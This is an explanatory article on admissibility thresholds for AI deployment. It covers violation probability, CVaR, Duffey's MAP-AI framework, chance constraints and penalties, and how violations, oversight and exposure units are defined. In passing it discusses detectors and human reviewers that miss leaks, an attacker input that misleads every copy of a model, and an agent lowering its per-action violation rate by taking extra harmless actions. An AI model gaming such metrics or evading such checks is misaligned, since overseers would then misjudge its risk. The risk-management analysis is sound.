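# Admissibility thresholds for deploying AI policies

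## What admissibility thresholds are

An organisation may want to use an AI agent, for instance to answer customers and issue refunds. It can let the agent act alone, have an employee approve some of the agent's actions (such as refunds above a certain sum), or decide not to deploy it. These options differ in how much they earn on average, and in how often and how badly they go wrong.

Admissibility thresholds are limits on risk that an organisation sets before it compares options by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The organisation first discards every option that is too likely to break a stated constraint or whose average loss in its worst cases is too large. It then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

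Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, states the rule for AI systems as a pair of inequalities. Write Π for the set of candidate policies and π for any one of them. Then:

A = { π in Π : p(π) ≤ ε and CVaR(π) ≤ κ }

Choose the π in A with the largest E[U(π)].

Here p(π) is the violation probability, the chance that the policy breaks a constraint over a stated exposure, such as one task or one year of operation. CVaR(π), the conditional value at risk, is the tail loss, meaning the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 5%. E[U(π)] is expected utility. The organisation chooses the two ceilings, the violation threshold ε and the tail-loss threshold κ. A is the set of admissible policies. If A is empty, no policy can be selected, and the organisation needs a fallback, such as handing the work to a person.

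### The terms, computed from one table

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, carried out by an AI system together with its safeguards and human checks. The organisation therefore approves or rejects the whole arrangement rather than the model alone. A model that must wait for an employee's approval is a different policy from the same model acting alone. Duffey therefore counts approval steps and overrides as parts of the policy, and asks evaluators to measure how much they change the outcomes instead of assuming that a human in the loop makes a system safe.

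Running a policy over the exposure produces one course of events, which Duffey calls a trajectory. A constraint is a condition that each trajectory either meets or breaks. Utility is a number for how good the trajectory is by the institution's standards. Duffey defines loss as utility with the sign reversed, so a utility of 10 is a loss of −10.

Suppose the refund agent acts alone for a month, and the constraint is that it must not disclose customer records. The figures below are invented, with utility in thousands of dollars.

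| What happens in the month | Probability | Utility | Loss | Breaks the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go out correctly | 0.90 | 10 | −10 | No |
| A few wrong refunds | 0.06 | −5 | 5 | No |
| Many wrong refunds | 0.03 | −20 | 20 | No |
| Customer records leak | 0.01 | −100 | 100 | Yes |

The violation probability is 0.01, since only the last row breaks the constraint. Expected utility is 0.90 × 10 − 0.06 × 5 − 0.03 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1.

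To calculate tail loss, we first have to find where the worst 5% of cases begins. This point is a quantile of the losses, called the value at risk in finance. It is the smallest loss such that at least 95% of the probability lies at or below it. In the table, the loss is −10 with 90% probability and 5 or less with 96% probability, so the value at risk is 5. The value at risk doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are, so it would still be 5 if the leak caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100.

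CVaR is the average loss in the tail. The worst 5% of cases consists of the leak (1 percentage point), the months with many wrong refunds (3 points) and one of the six points in the row above. Their average loss is (0.01 × 100 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.05, or 33. With the costlier leak, it would be 213.

Suppose the organisation sets ε at 0.02 and κ at 25. The policy meets the violation threshold, but its tail loss of 33 is too high, so it is inadmissible whatever its expected utility. With ε at 0.005 and κ at 40, it would meet the tail-loss limit but fail the violation threshold. The two limits overlap but are not interchangeable, because CVaR measures the size of losses whether or not a constraint was broken, while the violation probability measures only how likely a breach is. For example, the months with many wrong refunds break no constraint but contribute 12 of the 33.

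There is a trap in the arithmetic. For simulated data, Duffey's formula averages every loss at or above the quantile. Applied to this table, it would take in the whole row of months with a few wrong refunds, 10% of cases instead of 5%, and give a tail loss of 19. The policy would then pass a κ of 25. The gap appears because a lump of probability sits exactly at the quantile, and it disappears when losses vary smoothly. Still, an organisation that writes down κ had better write down the formula too. (CVaR has weaknesses of its own, apart from this one.)

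### Where the rule comes from

The idea of capping the chance of disaster comes from finance and industrial planning. In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule for investors. *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models* (Atwood, Watts and colleagues, 1988) summarises the rule as minimising the probability that income falls below a critical level. Safety is therefore the objective, and the size of any gain above that level doesn't matter. Lester Telser's later version is closer to the admissibility rule because it maximises expected income, subject to a cap on the probability of a low income.

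Atwood and colleagues applied Telser's criterion to a textbook farm that grows carrots, celery, cucumbers and peppers. The most profitable plan had an expected income of $77,996 and a one-in-six chance of earning less than $60,000. When they ruled out any plan that would have earned less than $60,000 in any year covered by the data, the best remaining plan had an expected income of $65,818, about $12,000 less. A threshold usually lowers the expected return in this way, and the calculation shows by how much.

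Chance constraints require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. They came out of a problem in scheduling heating oil production, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), Standard Oil of New Jersey had to plan the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The planners first modelled this as a game against nature and prepared for the worst move nature could make. The resulting plans wrongly treated the weather as a malevolent opponent with foresight. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could meet, and it had already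 fallen short several times. So the planners wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

Charnes and colleagues chose, from a given class of decision rules, the one with the best expected value among those that satisfy the chance constraints. A decision rule here is a policy, a function from what the planner has observed to what the planner does. If the condition must hold with probability at least 0.99, then ε is 0.01, which gives the violation half of the admissibility rule. Charnes and colleagues also distinguished constraints that must each hold with a given probability from constraints that must hold jointly. Two constraints that each fail 1% of the time both satisfy an individual limit of 1%, but the chance that at least one of them fails may be as high as 2%.

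Constrained Markov decision processes apply the same idea to sequential decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. The constrained version adds costs, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. A violation threshold can be written in this form by assigning a cost of 1 the first time a trajectory breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected total cost equal to the violation probability. CVaR is not an expected total cost of this kind, so a tail-loss threshold requires additional methods.

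### Duffey's framework for AI policies

*Admissibility Alignment*, a January 2026 preprint by Duffey, uses mostly existing mathematics to decide which policies an AI system may carry out. Duffey calls the framework MAP-AI, for "Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy", and claims no novelty for the simulation method. A scenario generator (a simulator, a test suite or a store of past data) supplies many possible situations. The evaluator runs each candidate policy through them and calculates the average utility, the share of runs that break a constraint and the CVaR. A filter then applies ε and κ to these estimates. Duffey says repeatedly that the estimates are conditional on the scenario generator, so a violation probability of 1% means 1% in the situations it produces.

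In the framework, an institution sets the thresholds, and they are kept outside the model. Duffey calls them "institutional decisions, not objective truths", so the same policy, with the same behaviour, can be admissible for one organisation and inadmissible for another. An organisation can also tighten its limits without retraining anything. Work on constrained decision processes usually takes the limits as given, and Duffey argues that it mostly leaves out this outside control and the option of referring a decision upwards.

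The other addition is a certificate that records how a replacement policy was chosen. When the policy in use fails a threshold, the system blocks it and compares a finite list of alternatives. It drops those that break a hard limit, ranks the rest by a fixed order of priorities, breaks any ties by a fixed rule and issues the certificate. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the thresholds and priorities in force, the identity of the chosen policy, its measured risks and a trace of the comparison. An auditor who enters the same inputs will get the same decision. This helps with accountability, but the recorded risk estimates will still be bad if the scenario generator left out the situations that matter.

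Most of the paper follows the rule stated at the outset and ranks admissible policies by expected utility. But the priorities in the certificate procedure can also put lower risk ahead of higher utility, even among policies that have already passed the thresholds. An organisation that adopted that ordering would be using a more cautious rule, and its choice of policy would depend less on the thresholds.

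An agent's decision has three possible results. The agent acts if its policy is admissible and has the highest expected utility of the admissible policies. If the policy is inadmissible but referral to a human is admissible, the decision goes to the human. Otherwise the system aborts the action.

The paper doesn't report any test on a deployed system. Its figures come from one simulation of two simple policies in an invented environment, and it also describes an agent that uses software tools but gives no numbers for it. The paper is good evidence that the rule can be written precisely enough to program, but it is not evidence that an organisation using the rule would have fewer accidents.

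### Penalties, capability thresholds and the statisticians' "admissible"

Instead of setting a threshold, an organisation could subtract from each policy's expected utility a penalty proportional to the probability of a violation, and choose the policy with the highest score. It would then have to decide how much benefit justifies a given increase in risk, and a large enough benefit would always justify a bit more. Under a threshold, no benefit justifies exceeding the limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, worked out the difference for investors who care about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. Penalising ruin is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, with a utility function that drops suddenly at the ruin level. No utility function reproduces a fixed limit on the probability of ruin, though whether that is a fault in the limit is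 disputed.

The two methods can also select different options, and Arzac gives a case in which no penalty would make them agree. An investor divides money between two assets and considers three portfolios. Their probabilities of ruin are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, and their expected wealth is 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. A limit of 0.60 on the probability of ruin selects the middle portfolio, but no penalty does. An investor whose penalty is mild enough to accept 0.20 more risk of ruin for a gain of 0.08 will also accept another 0.20 for a gain of 0.15, and so chooses the riskiest portfolio. An investor with a harsher penalty prefers the safest portfolio to the middle one.

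Capability thresholds, which AI developers use in their safety policies, limit something else again. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define them as levels of model ability at which a developer must add safety measures. Ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, they point out, because harm also depends on such things as how many malicious people can use the model and how well society has prepared. They keep the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and in that vocabulary ε and κ are risk thresholds. (Both kinds belong to the wider family of risk acceptance criteria, the stated conditions under which an organisation will run a risk.)

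A model that can help with a serious cyberattack crosses a capability threshold regardless of how its owner intends to run it, and the developer must then add safeguards. Under the admissibility rule, the same model might fail when it acts alone and pass when it has fewer tools and a human approves its actions. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the risk itself. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought such estimates too unreliable to settle a decision, and advised companies to treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several. Under Duffey's rule, a risk estimate alone can block deployment.

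The word "admissible" can be confusing because it has other technical meanings. In statistical decision theory, a decision rule is admissible if no rival does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. This definition compares rules with one another and sets no limit on risk. A reckless policy can therefore be admissible because it earns more than any rival when nothing goes wrong, and a policy well inside both thresholds can be inadmissible because another policy is better in every state. Charnes and colleagues used the word for the class of decision rules that the planner is willing to consider before applying any chance constraint. Duffey's usage is closest to that of Arzac, whose "maximum admissible probability" of ruin meant the highest probability that the investor would allow.

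## A worked decision with and without the thresholds

The simulation in Duffey's paper is small enough to solve exactly, so it is a good example of how the thresholds affect a decision. A system runs for 20 steps, starting in a normal state. At each step it has a 2% chance of entering an adverse state, which lasts until the end of the run. Duffey doesn't specify what the adverse state is, but it could represent an attack on the system or a change in its surroundings that nobody prepared it for.

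Two policies face this risk. The aggressive policy earns 1.2 units of utility in each normal step, and the cautious policy earns 1.0. Both lose 2 units in each adverse step, and the aggressive policy also loses a one-time 10 units when the adverse state begins. A run breaks the constraint if its total utility is −40 or less.

### The exact figures

Each policy's total depends only on when the adverse state arrives. If it arrives at step 1, the cautious policy goes through 20 adverse steps and ends at −40, while the aggressive policy ends at −50. Each step of delay replaces a loss of 2 with a gain, which adds 3 to the cautious total and 3.2 to the aggressive one.

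| Adverse state arrives | Probability | Aggressive total | Cautious total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2.00% | −50.0 | −40 |
| Step 2 | 1.96% | −46.8 | −37 |
| Step 3 | 1.92% | −43.6 | −34 |
| Step 4 | 1.88% | −40.4 | −31 |
| Step 5 | 1.84% | −37.2 | −28 |
| Steps 6 to 20 | 23.63% | −34.0 to 10.8 | −25 to 17 |
| Never | 66.76% | 24.0 | 20 |

The aggressive policy breaks the constraint if the adverse state arrives in the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.76%. The cautious policy breaks it only if the adverse state arrives at step 1, which has a probability of 2%. In that case its total is exactly −40, and the constraint prohibits totals of −40 or less. If the constraint prohibited only totals below −40, the cautious policy would never break it.

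Expected utility depends on the average number of normal steps, which is 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98²⁰, or 16.2872. That leaves an average of 3.7128 adverse steps. The cautious policy's expected utility is 16.2872 − 2 × 3.7128, or 8.86. The aggressive policy's is 1.2 × 16.2872 − 2 × 3.7128 − 10 × 0.3324, or 8.80, where 0.3324 is the chance that the adverse state arrives at all.

The worst 5% of runs are those where the adverse state arrives at step 1 or 2, plus about half of those where it arrives at step 3. The average loss in these runs is 47.4 for the aggressive policy and 37.6 for the cautious one.

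Duffey estimated the same quantities from 200,000 simulated runs of each policy:

| | Aggressive, exact | Aggressive, simulated | Cautious, exact | Cautious, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.80 | 8.753 | 8.86 | 8.874 |
| Violation probability | 7.76% | 7.818% | 2.00% | 2.035% |
| Tail loss (worst 5%) | 47.41 | 47.443 | 37.58 | 37.604 |

The exact violation probabilities and tail losses all fall within Duffey's 95% intervals. The exact solution also clarifies two details in the paper. The state must be able to change before the first payoff, because otherwise the cautious policy could never reach −40. The program also seems to have averaged exactly the worst 5% of runs, whereas the formula printed in the paper would have averaged the worst 5.9% and given tail losses of 46.8 and 37.0.

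With the payoffs Duffey chose, the cautious policy has both the higher expected utility and the lower risk, so an organisation with no thresholds would also have chosen it. The example therefore doesn't support Duffey's claim that expected utility alone is not enough to choose between policies. The difference in expected utility is small (0.07), and the aggressive policy would have the higher expected utility if it earned more than about 1.204 per normal step.

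The paper also gives no values for ε and κ. It reports that the aggressive policy fails both limits and the cautious one passes, so ε must lie between 2% and 7.8%, and κ between 37.6 and 47.4. Duffey says the thresholds do reverse the choice in the paper's other example, the tool-using agent, whose autonomous policy has the highest expected utility but is inadmissible. This example matters more, but the paper gives no numbers to support the claim.

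The example also doesn't fit Duffey's claim that modest increases in how often adverse conditions occur can affect tail risk disproportionately while leaving expected utility largely unchanged. Raising the chance of entering the adverse state from 2% to 3% per step cuts the cautious policy's expected utility by more than half, from 8.86 to 4.25, but raises its tail loss only from 37.6 to 38.8. The worst 5% of runs already went wrong almost at once, so they had little room to get worse.

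### A version in which the thresholds change the choice

A small change to the example produces a real conflict. Suppose the aggressive policy earns 1.3 per normal step instead of 1.2. Its expected utility rises to 10.42, which is 1.56 more than the cautious policy's. Its violation probability is still 7.76%, because a run in which the adverse state arrives at step 4 now ends at −40.1, still just over the line. Its tail loss is 47.3. An organisation that maximises expected utility will now choose the aggressive policy, but one with thresholds may not:

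| Thresholds | Aggressive | Cautious | Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5%, κ = 40 | Fails both | Passes | Cautious | 8.86 |
| ε = 8%, κ = 40 | Fails κ | Passes | Cautious | 8.86 |
| ε = 8%, κ = 50 | Passes | Passes | Aggressive | 10.42 |
| ε = 1%, any κ | Fails ε | Fails ε | None | Depends on the fallback |

With ε at 5% and κ at 40, the thresholds reduce the organisation's expected earnings by 1.56 units per run, or 15%. This reduction results from the two thresholds together. Relaxing ε to 8% recovers none of it while κ stays at 40, because the aggressive policy still fails on tail loss.

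The choice of policy changes in jumps. If κ is loose enough not to matter, an organisation can raise ε from 2% to 7.7% without changing its choice. At 7.8%, it switches to the aggressive policy, and the violation probability of the policy in use rises from 2% to 7.76%. Duffey acknowledges that small changes in tolerance can have large effects on the admissible set, and treats this sensitivity as something to measure rather than a defect. That seems right, but an organisation can only measure it by trying thresholds on both sides of the ones it has chosen. It should worry most when a policy is close to a limit. For instance, the cautious policy meets a limit of exactly 2%, but Duffey's simulated estimate of 2.035% would have failed it through sampling error alone.

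A policy's measured risk can also change abruptly. If the aggressive policy earned 1.34 per normal step, runs in which the adverse state arrived at step 4 would end at −39.98 and no longer count as violations. The violation probability would drop from 7.76% to 5.88%, although the policy would behave the same way and those runs would end only 0.12 higher.

The expected utility lost to a threshold also depends on which policies are on the list. Consider a third policy that acts cautiously for the first four steps and aggressively afterwards, and suppose that it incurs the penalty of 10 only if it is acting aggressively when the adverse state arrives. Runs fall below −40 when the adverse state arrives early, which is when this policy is cautious. Its violation probability is 2%, the same as the cautious policy's, and its tail loss is 38.6. It passes both thresholds with an expected utility of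 10.06, so the thresholds now reduce expected utility by 0.36 instead of 1.56. An organisation that loses too much expected utility to its thresholds might do better to look for more candidate policies before it loosens the limits.

### The implied price of a violation

In the original comparison, where the aggressive policy earns 1.3, choosing the cautious policy means the organisation gives up 1.56 units per run and reduces the violation probability by 5.76 percentage points. Over 100 runs, it gives up 156 units and avoids about 5.8 violations. That is about 27 units for each violation avoided, more than the 20 units that a perfect run of the cautious policy earns.

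An organisation that maximises expected utility could penalise violations instead of capping them. With a penalty of 20 per violation, the aggressive policy scores 10.42 − 20 × 0.0776, or 8.87, and the cautious one scores 8.86 − 20 × 0.02, or 8.46, so the organisation chooses the aggressive policy. With a penalty of 40, the scores are 7.32 and 8.06, and it chooses the cautious policy. The two policies score the same at a penalty of about 27, and above that the organisation makes the same choice as one with ε at 5% and κ at 40. The penalty comes on top of the losses that the utility figures already include, so with a penalty of 27, a run that ends at −40.1 would count as about −67.

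A charge of this kind is called a Lagrange multiplier. It replaces a constraint with a deduction from the objective, proportional to the quantity the constraint limits. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates the theorem that justifies this replacement. Suppose a policy has the highest score after the deduction, for some multiplier. Any policy that is no more likely to cause a violation has an equal or smaller deduction, so if its expected utility were higher, its score would be higher too. The top-scoring policy therefore has the highest expected utility of all policies that are at least as safe. The argument doesn't require smooth functions or a continuous range of options. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called the method "fail-safe" because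 any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may not find one.

It may fail when there are only a few separate options. With ε at 5%, the theorem would guarantee the answer if some positive price selected a policy with a violation probability of exactly 5%, but none does. Prices above 27 select the policy with 2%, and lower prices select the one with 7.76%. Prices above 27 still give the right answer here because no candidate lies between 2% and 5%. If one did, it might not be selected at any price, as happened with the middle portfolio in Arzac's example.

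*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a different penalty for training language models to be helpful without being harmful. The penalty is zero as long as the expected harm stays within the limit, and applies only to the excess. If ε is 5%, the cautious policy incurs no penalty and the aggressive policy is penalized for an excess of 2.76 percentage points, so a rate above about 57 per unit of excess rules out the aggressive policy. The same method selects Arzac's middle portfolio. With a limit of 0.60 on the probability of ruin, only the riskiest portfolio is penalized, and any rate above 1 removes its advantage. This penalty works much like a threshold, except that a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. It also differs from a fixed penalty per violation, since risk within the limit is not penalized.

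The implied price is useful to an organisation that has chosen a threshold without much to go on. Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, recommend constraints for objectives that are hard to express in the same unit as the others, such as staying alive and saving money. They also point out that the multiplier measures how much the best attainable result would change if the limit moved. So an organisation that sets a threshold in order to avoid pricing a violation ends up with a price anyway, and can ask whether it finds that price reasonable. If 27 units is far more than it would pay to prevent a violation by other means, the threshold is probably too strict. (Whether it is irrational to insist on the threshold regardless is a separate dispute.)

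The ratio of 27 units given up per unit of violation risk depends on which candidates are on the list. If the list includes the policy that starts cautiously, accepting the last 5.76 percentage points of risk gains only 0.36 units, and the ratio falls to about 6. The ratio also attributes the whole reduction of 1.56 units to violations, although κ excludes the aggressive policy as well. Dividing the same 1.56 by the difference in tail loss gives 0.16 per unit of tail loss, and two policies are too few to show how much of the reduction is due to each threshold.

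Some training methods adjust the penalty for risk during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the risk limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) adjusts a multiplier this way to enforce limits on CVaR and on violation probability. The method assumes that at least one policy has risk strictly below the limit. In the example with ε at 1%, both policies exceed the limit, so the penalty would keep rising.

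Raising the penalty for violations may not lead a training algorithm to a safe option, even when one exists. Andrieu and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm must choose a number as close to 1 as possible, subject to a 70% chance that it stays below a random quantity averaging −2. The correct answer is about −2.05, with a penalty multiplier of 0.88. An algorithm that starts near 1 and moves in small steps will stay there even as the penalty rises, because a violation is almost certain at every nearby point and no small step makes it noticeably less likely. Comparing a short list of finished policies, as Duffey's rule does, avoids this problem.

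### Choosing between the policies at random

The organisation could get some of the aggressive policy's benefit and stay under the violation threshold by picking a policy at random before each run, choosing the aggressive one 52% of the time. The violation probability is then 0.52 × 7.76% + 0.48 × 2%, which is just under 5%. Expected utility is 9.67, so the mix recovers about half of the 1.56 lost by applying the threshold.

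Duffey's definition of a policy allows random choices, so the mix is a legitimate candidate if someone lists it. Brooks and Geoffrion showed that once mixes are allowed, finding the best one is a linear programming problem, and the best mix needs at most one more option than there are constraints. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes a similar result for sequential decisions with limits on expected costs. With one constraint, an optimal policy can be a random choice, made once at the start, between two deterministic policies.

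Mixing also makes the multiplier of 27 exact, because each extra percentage point of ε then allows a little more use of the aggressive policy and adds about 0.27 to expected utility. Without mixing, relaxing ε brings no gain until the limit reaches 7.76%, when expected utility rises by the full 1.56. Language models already choose their responses at random, which makes multipliers easier to use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses the problem of making responses as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm within a budget. Because the policy is a probability distribution over responses, the problem has the mathematical form that guarantees a suitable multiplier, so the method can search for one number instead of searching over all possible policies. It looks for the multiplier at which expected harm just meets the budget, or sets it to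 zero if expected harm would stay within the budget anyway.

The tail-loss threshold is harder to satisfy by mixing. The 52% mix has a tail loss of 44.1, so a κ of 40 rules it out. Its tail loss is higher than the weighted average of the two policies' tail losses, 42.7, because the aggressive policy's bad runs are worse and make up more than their share of the tail. The organisation uses the aggressive policy in 52% of all runs, but that policy accounts for 81% of the worst 5%.

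This holds for CVaR in general. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, explain that CVaR is concave in the probability distribution, so the tail loss of a mix is at least the weighted average of the separate policies' tail losses. To calculate CVaR, one can try every possible cut-off for the tail and keep the lowest result. Each policy on its own can use the cut-off that gives it the lowest result, while a mix must use one cut-off for both. The violation probability of a mix, by contrast, is exactly the weighted average of the separate violation probabilities.

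A κ of 40 still allows some mixing. If the organisation chooses the aggressive policy 16% of the time, the tail loss is 39.9, the violation probability is 2.9% and expected utility is 9.11, a gain of 0.25 over the cautious policy alone. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, proved that random choice brings no benefit when the aim is to minimise a risk measure with this kind of property and the probabilities are known. The organisation instead wants as much expected utility as the ceiling allows, and mixing lets it use the room between the cautious policy's tail loss of 37.6 and the ceiling of 40.

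An organisation may still have reason to reject a mix. Once the random draw has selected the aggressive policy, the chance of a violation in that run is 7.76%, and anyone affected might reasonably object that the limit was supposed to be 5%. An organisation can prevent this by requiring the limits to hold after the draw as well as before it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies sequential decisions in which the limits must also hold at every later point the policy can reach. Under that requirement, a mix is admissible only if each policy in it is admissible, so there is always an optimal policy that involves no random choice. In the example, this excludes both the 16% mix and the 52% mix, leaving the cautious policy at the full cost of 1.56.

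## Defining a violation and the exposure it is counted over

In Duffey's simulation, a run broke the constraint if its total utility was −40 or less, and a program could check this by adding up the payoffs. Most real constraints are harder to check. Suppose an organisation tells its refund agent not to disclose customer records. Reviewers may disagree about whether the agent breaks this rule if it confirms to a stranger that a certain person is a customer, or if it writes a message full of personal details that a filter then blocks.

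A constraint is easier to check if it states what event it prohibits, who or what detects that event, over what period the organisation counts, and which safeguards belong to the policy. For the refund agent, it might read:

No message that leaves the company during a task may contain a name, address, order or payment detail from the record of anyone except the customer the agent is serving. A classifier reads every outgoing message, and the privacy team checks the messages it flags and a random sample of the rest. The company counts the tasks with at least one message that broke this rule over a calendar year, including leaks it discovers up to six months later. If a filter or an employee stops a message that would have broken the rule, it counts as an attempt, not a violation.

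The random sample is needed to find what the classifier misses. The six extra months are for leaks that are discovered only when a customer complains. The violation probability compared with ε must also be defined over a period or some other unit of exposure. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) similarly defines AI risk as the expected harm over a specified time horizon, and adds that this risk depends on the deployment as well as the model.

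### Violations that only a sequence of steps reveals

An agent may be doing its job when it reads a customer database or sends an email, but if it reads the database and then emails someone outside the company, it may have leaked data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) therefore argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many violations are properties of the whole sequence of steps, which they call the execution path. Ordinary access control checks only who is acting and the type of action, so an agent with permission to read and to send could leak data.

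Their rules therefore take the earlier steps into account. One blocks any use of personal data unless a step that checks for such data has already run. Another blocks external actions by high-risk agents until the path contains a human approval. A third needs records from several agents at once. In a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but together they have crossed the barrier. (The paper calls these rules "policies", but in the terms used here they are constraints and safeguards.)

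The organisation can check a step before it happens, which can prevent a violation, or afterwards, which can only record it. Checking afterwards may be the only option if an outside company runs the agent and supplies only its logs. Either kind of check can miss violations if the steps are too coarse. For example, if the agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the checker may not see what happens inside the script.

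Rules like these are easy to check because most of them are either followed or broken on a given path. But they often cover a procedure rather than a harm. If an employee approves an email without reading it, the approval rule is satisfied even if the email leaks data. An organisation that wants to limit leaks should define the violation as the leak, and treat the approval rule as one of the safeguards that make leaks less likely.

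### Counting the safeguards

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of the harm. The second factor depends on oversight, such as how quickly someone notices a failure and whether they can stop it.

Suppose the model behind the refund agent writes a message that would leak data in 1 task in 1,000, and reviewers stop 95% of these messages. The policy then leaks data in 1 task in 20,000. Risk managers call the 1-in-1,000 rate inherent risk and the 1-in-20,000 rate residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most mature safety-critical industries use both concepts to judge whether a system is acceptable. The admissibility rule applies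 to the residual risk because the policy includes the reviewers.

That figure holds only while the reviewers work as well as they did in the test. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents can produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve everything. If the reviewers stop only 70% of the bad messages, the policy leaks in about 1 task in 3,300, six times as often as before, even though the model hasn't changed. Logging the blocked attempts lets the organisation see whether a rise in leaks comes from the model or from the reviewers.

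The organisation must also decide which components count as part of the system. The refund agent may rely on another company's model, a payment service and an email provider. Ziosi and colleagues report that no standardised way exists to list such dependencies and identify who is responsible for each. If the organisation excludes the email provider, a leak there is not counted.

### What the detector misses

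A detector that misses violations makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the agent leaks data in 2% of test tasks and ε is 1.5%. The organisation runs 10,000 tasks, which produce 200 leaks. If the detector catches 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, it reports 120. The measured violation probability is then 1.2%, which is below ε, so an inadmissible policy passes.

The organisation can correct the measured rate, m, if it knows how often the detector errs. When the detector catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless tasks, the true rate is (m − f) / (s − f), or 1.2% / 0.6 = 2% in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction when a language model does the judging, as is now common, and estimates the judge's error rates from cases that people have also labelled.

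*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction magnifies errors when s − f is small, and that it can mislead when an evaluator uses one set of error rates to compare several models. Suppose a second policy leaks in 2.5% of tasks, but its leaks are subtler and the detector catches only 40% of them, so the measured rate is 1.0%. If the organisation assumes that the detector catches 60%, as it did for the first policy, it will "correct" the measured rate to 1.7% and conclude that the second policy is safer.

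False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. If the agent leaks data in 1 task in 100,000 and the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 1,000, a million tasks produce 10 leaks and about 1,000 false alarms. The organisation will have to check the flagged cases by hand, which removes the false alarms but does not find leaks that the detector missed.

### Per action, per task, per year or per fleet

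A limit of 1 in 100,000 can be lax or extremely strict, depending on the unit. Consider a service that handles a million tasks a day, with 20 actions per task, and runs 1,000 copies of its agent. If violations are independent and the service is exactly at the limit, the yearly totals are:

| The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to | Units in a year | Expected violations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 7.3 billion | 73,000 |
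| Each task | 365 million | 3,650 |
| Each copy of the agent, per year | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| The whole fleet, per year | 1 | 0.00001 |

The per-task limit allows ten violations a day. That may be acceptable to someone who uses the service a few times a year, but not to a regulator who has to deal with 3,650 leaks a year.

To convert a yearly limit into a limit per task, let q be the probability of a violation in one task. If violations occur independently across tasks, the chance of at least one in n tasks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose the organisation runs 365 million tasks a year and will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of any violation in that time. Then q can be at most about 2.7 × 10⁻¹², or one violation in 365 billion tasks. No organisation could run enough test tasks to confirm a rate that low directly.

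Limits per action and per task are also open to manipulation, deliberate or not. An agent can lower its violation rate per action by taking more harmless actions, and a company can lower its rate per task by splitting each job into several tasks. The risk per task also depends on the task's length. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, a task of 5 steps has a 0.05% chance of at least one, and a task of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance.

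Under a per-task limit, a service that doubles its traffic can have twice as many violations and still pass. A yearly limit for the whole fleet gets stricter per task as traffic grows, which makes sense if the harm falls on the public as a whole. Established industries choose units that suit their activity, such as the flight-hour in aviation and the plant-year in nuclear power. For an AI service, it seems sensible to set both a per-task limit to protect the individual user and a yearly limit to control the total.

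### Copies that fail together

These conversions assume that tasks fail independently, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. The copies have the same weights and usually the same instructions and tools, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. An attacker who finds a message that makes one copy leak data can send it to all of them. A faulty update may also reach every copy on the same day.

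Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a failure of this kind in 2012, without any language models. As Srivastava and Sah recount, a configuration error in new trading software reactivated old code that should have stayed dormant. The system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. There was one fault, and the software repeated it automatically. (Srivastava and Sah also calculate that the deployment had a 98% probability of failing, but they infer this from the size of the loss. A single event can't establish such a figure.)

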